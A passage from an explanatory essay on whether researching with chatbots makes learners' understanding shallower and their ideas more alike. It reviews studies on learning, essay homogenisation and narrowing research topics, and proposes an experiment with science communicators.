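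What the AI replaces also matters. *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (2026) compared a chatbot with a text-based game and an essay about recycling and public transport. A day later, the chatbot users answered an average of 2.9 out of five questions correctly, compared with 2.6 for the game players and 2.1 for the essay readers. The differences weren't statistically significant, but it would make sense for people to learn more from a conversation than from an essay, which they can read without thinking. Searching the web requires more of the learner than using a chatbot or reading an essay.

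Scores can also mislead if students earn them while they still have access to the AI. Bergh and Vassar's ChatGPT users would look like the better learners if judged only by their programming marks. The same can happen with creativity. *When disclosure rules are not enough* mentions an experiment in which people solved problems more creatively with ChatGPT, then lost the advantage when they worked alone.

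Green's rules permit a communicator to use a chatbot in ways that could either help or harm her understanding. If she reads six papers and asks it to quiz her on them, she is using it roughly as the successful students did, but if she asks it for notes on the papers instead, she is in the same position as the people who wrote dull advice about vegetable gardens.

### Whether people end up with the same ideas

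Melumad and Yun also found that people who learned from AI summaries wrote advice that was more alike. Kosmyna and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the essays they studied. On the StarTalk podcast episode *Your Brain on ChatGPT with Nataliya Kosmyna*, she said that ChatGPT users who wrote about happiness kept mentioning careers, while web searchers wrote about giving and the unaided writers about "true happiness". All were of similar age and from the same few universities. But the web searchers' essays were also more alike than those written without help, so chatbots aren't the only tools that push people towards the same ideas.

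Part of the reason is that chatbots repeat themselves. *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2025) tested 27 models on 155 topics, using 200 phrasings of the request taken from real conversations, and counted how many different claims about the world each model produced. Nearly all the models offered less variety than a basic web search. Newer models offered more variety than older ones, and retrieving documents before answering also helped, although the benefit varied between cultures. A communicator who uses a current chatbot with web search should therefore see less repetition than most of these results imply.

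Pictures can have the same effect as text. *PAUSE* cites a study of novice designers who used the image generator Midjourney. Their designs varied less than those of people who used a simple image search or no aid, and they often copied details from the AI's pictures.

Scientists may be converging on the same topics too. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao and colleagues analysed scientific papers and found that researchers who used AI produced more but collectively covered a narrower range of topics. This is probably because AI works best where data are plentiful, which gives each scientist a good reason to move towards the same data-rich questions. Much of the AI in the study was data analysis software, some of it far older than ChatGPT, so the result is only indirect evidence about people who use chatbots to find papers.

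### Wider for one person, narrower for the group

Green said in his apology that ChatGPT had led him to many papers he didn't know existed, which is the best argument against his complaint. In *Science*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analyzed data from three large repositories of research papers and also found that scientists who adopted language models discovered a more diverse range of earlier work. In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) studied everyday browsing and linked language model use with more exploration by individuals. In the physics study by Hell and colleagues, ChatGPT found relevant papers that the experts had missed.

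A tool can widen each person's reading and still make everyone's reading more alike. Suppose ten communicators are each making a video about mantis shrimps, and there are 40 useful papers. Without AI, each finds four papers at random. The chance that all ten miss a particular paper is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so together they find about 26 of the 40. Now suppose each asks a chatbot, which always recommends eight papers from the same 12. Each communicator reads twice as many papers and probably discovers something new, but together they read at most 12.

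Each of the ten communicators could truthfully say that the chatbot had broadened her research, so none of them would notice the loss. Nor would someone who watched only one of their videos. A viewer who watched several would hear the same experiments described repeatedly, and might mistake the repetition for independent agreement.

The size of the loss depends heavily on how people would have searched without the chatbot. Most people don't pick papers at random but start with the first page of Google or whatever a university has just publicised. If each of the ten had chosen four papers from the same 15 prominent ones, they would have found about 14 between them, only two more than with the chatbot. Convergence is therefore a bigger worry for someone like Green, who used to follow citations from paper to paper, than for someone who always stopped at the first page of results.

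Green's rule that a human must supply the thesis doesn't prevent communicators from converging, because ten people who read the same few papers may each arrive at the same idea on their own. Raven Baxter's habit of asking other scientists protects against this better, since two communicators are unlikely to call the same scientist.

### From students to an experienced communicator

Most participants in the learning experiments were students or people recruited online. Green's experience should help him notice when an account seems too neat and ask what is missing. But on the unfamiliar subjects where he found AI most useful, he may know little more than an undergraduate.

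Green also has much more reason to make an effort than a participant in an experiment, who faces no consequences for writing bad advice about vegetables. He could embarrass himself in front of millions, though his deadlines may have weakened that incentive.

The largest difference is that Green says he went on to read the papers. Melumad and Yun's participants rarely looked at the sources once they had a summary, so the experiments don't show what happens to people who do. Someone who reads six papers closely has to interpret and compare them herself, and that work seems to produce deeper knowledge. The experiments therefore give little reason to think that finding papers with a chatbot made Green's understanding shallower, but they do give good reason to worry about the AI-generated notes, at least where he relied on those instead of the papers.

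Reading the papers does less to prevent convergence, because the chatbot may have recommended the same ones to other people. Convergence is closer to Green's complaint, since he said he had lost his own way into topics, not that he understood them badly.

His impression could still be mistaken. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* cites a study in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported being more engaged but did worse on a test than students who used traditional methods. People can evidently misjudge how a tool affects them, and Green was writing in the middle of a scandal that gave him reason to think badly of ChatGPT. Hurrying from one project to the next would also have left him little time to explore a subject, with or without AI.

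### A study of science communicators

An experiment with working communicators could separate these explanations. Researchers might recruit 120 of them and choose four topics that few of them know well. Each would use a different research method for each topic, then write a short script on it entirely herself.

| Method | How she researches the topic |
|---|---|
| Own search | Follows search results and citations, with AI features switched off |
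| AI search | Asks a chatbot for papers, then reads them and makes her own notes |
| AI notes | Works from a chatbot's notes and checks their claims against the papers |
| Own search, then AI | Searches alone for the first half of the time, then asks a chatbot what she has missed |

The last method tests Kosmyna's suggestion on StarTalk that people might benefit from AI if they first learned the basics without it, though she stressed that this still needs proof. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* discusses the reverse order, in which students use AI to clarify a question and find keywords, then check and revise the answer with a search engine. The researchers could add that as a fifth method if they could include more scripts.

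If the researchers balanced the order of topics and methods, they would have 30 scripts for each combination. Communicators would have up to two days per script but could stop early, because AI changes how tempting that is. The researchers would record the hours each communicator spent and the papers she opened.

A specialist who didn't know which method the communicator had used would test her understanding by questioning her straight away and again a month later. She would answer without notes. Some questions should concern an unfamiliar experiment, so that she would have to apply what she knew. The researchers would measure convergence by counting how often the same papers, examples and theses recurred across the 30 scripts in each combination. Specialists should also rate the scripts, since variety is no advantage if it comes from people misunderstanding the subject in different ways.

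If communicators did as well in the interviews after searching with AI as after searching on their own, but worse after using AI notes, that would support a rule against relying on AI notes alone. If the AI-search scripts also relied on the same few papers, Green would be right that something was lost, even though each communicator understood her subject. If those scripts were as varied as the ones from communicators' own searches, haste would better explain what went wrong for him.

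The experiment would probably underestimate any harm, because communicators who knew a specialist would question them would read more carefully than they do on an ordinary deadline. Researchers could partly correct for this by asking some participants to log their normal work for six months, including which papers they found with AI and which they read to the end.
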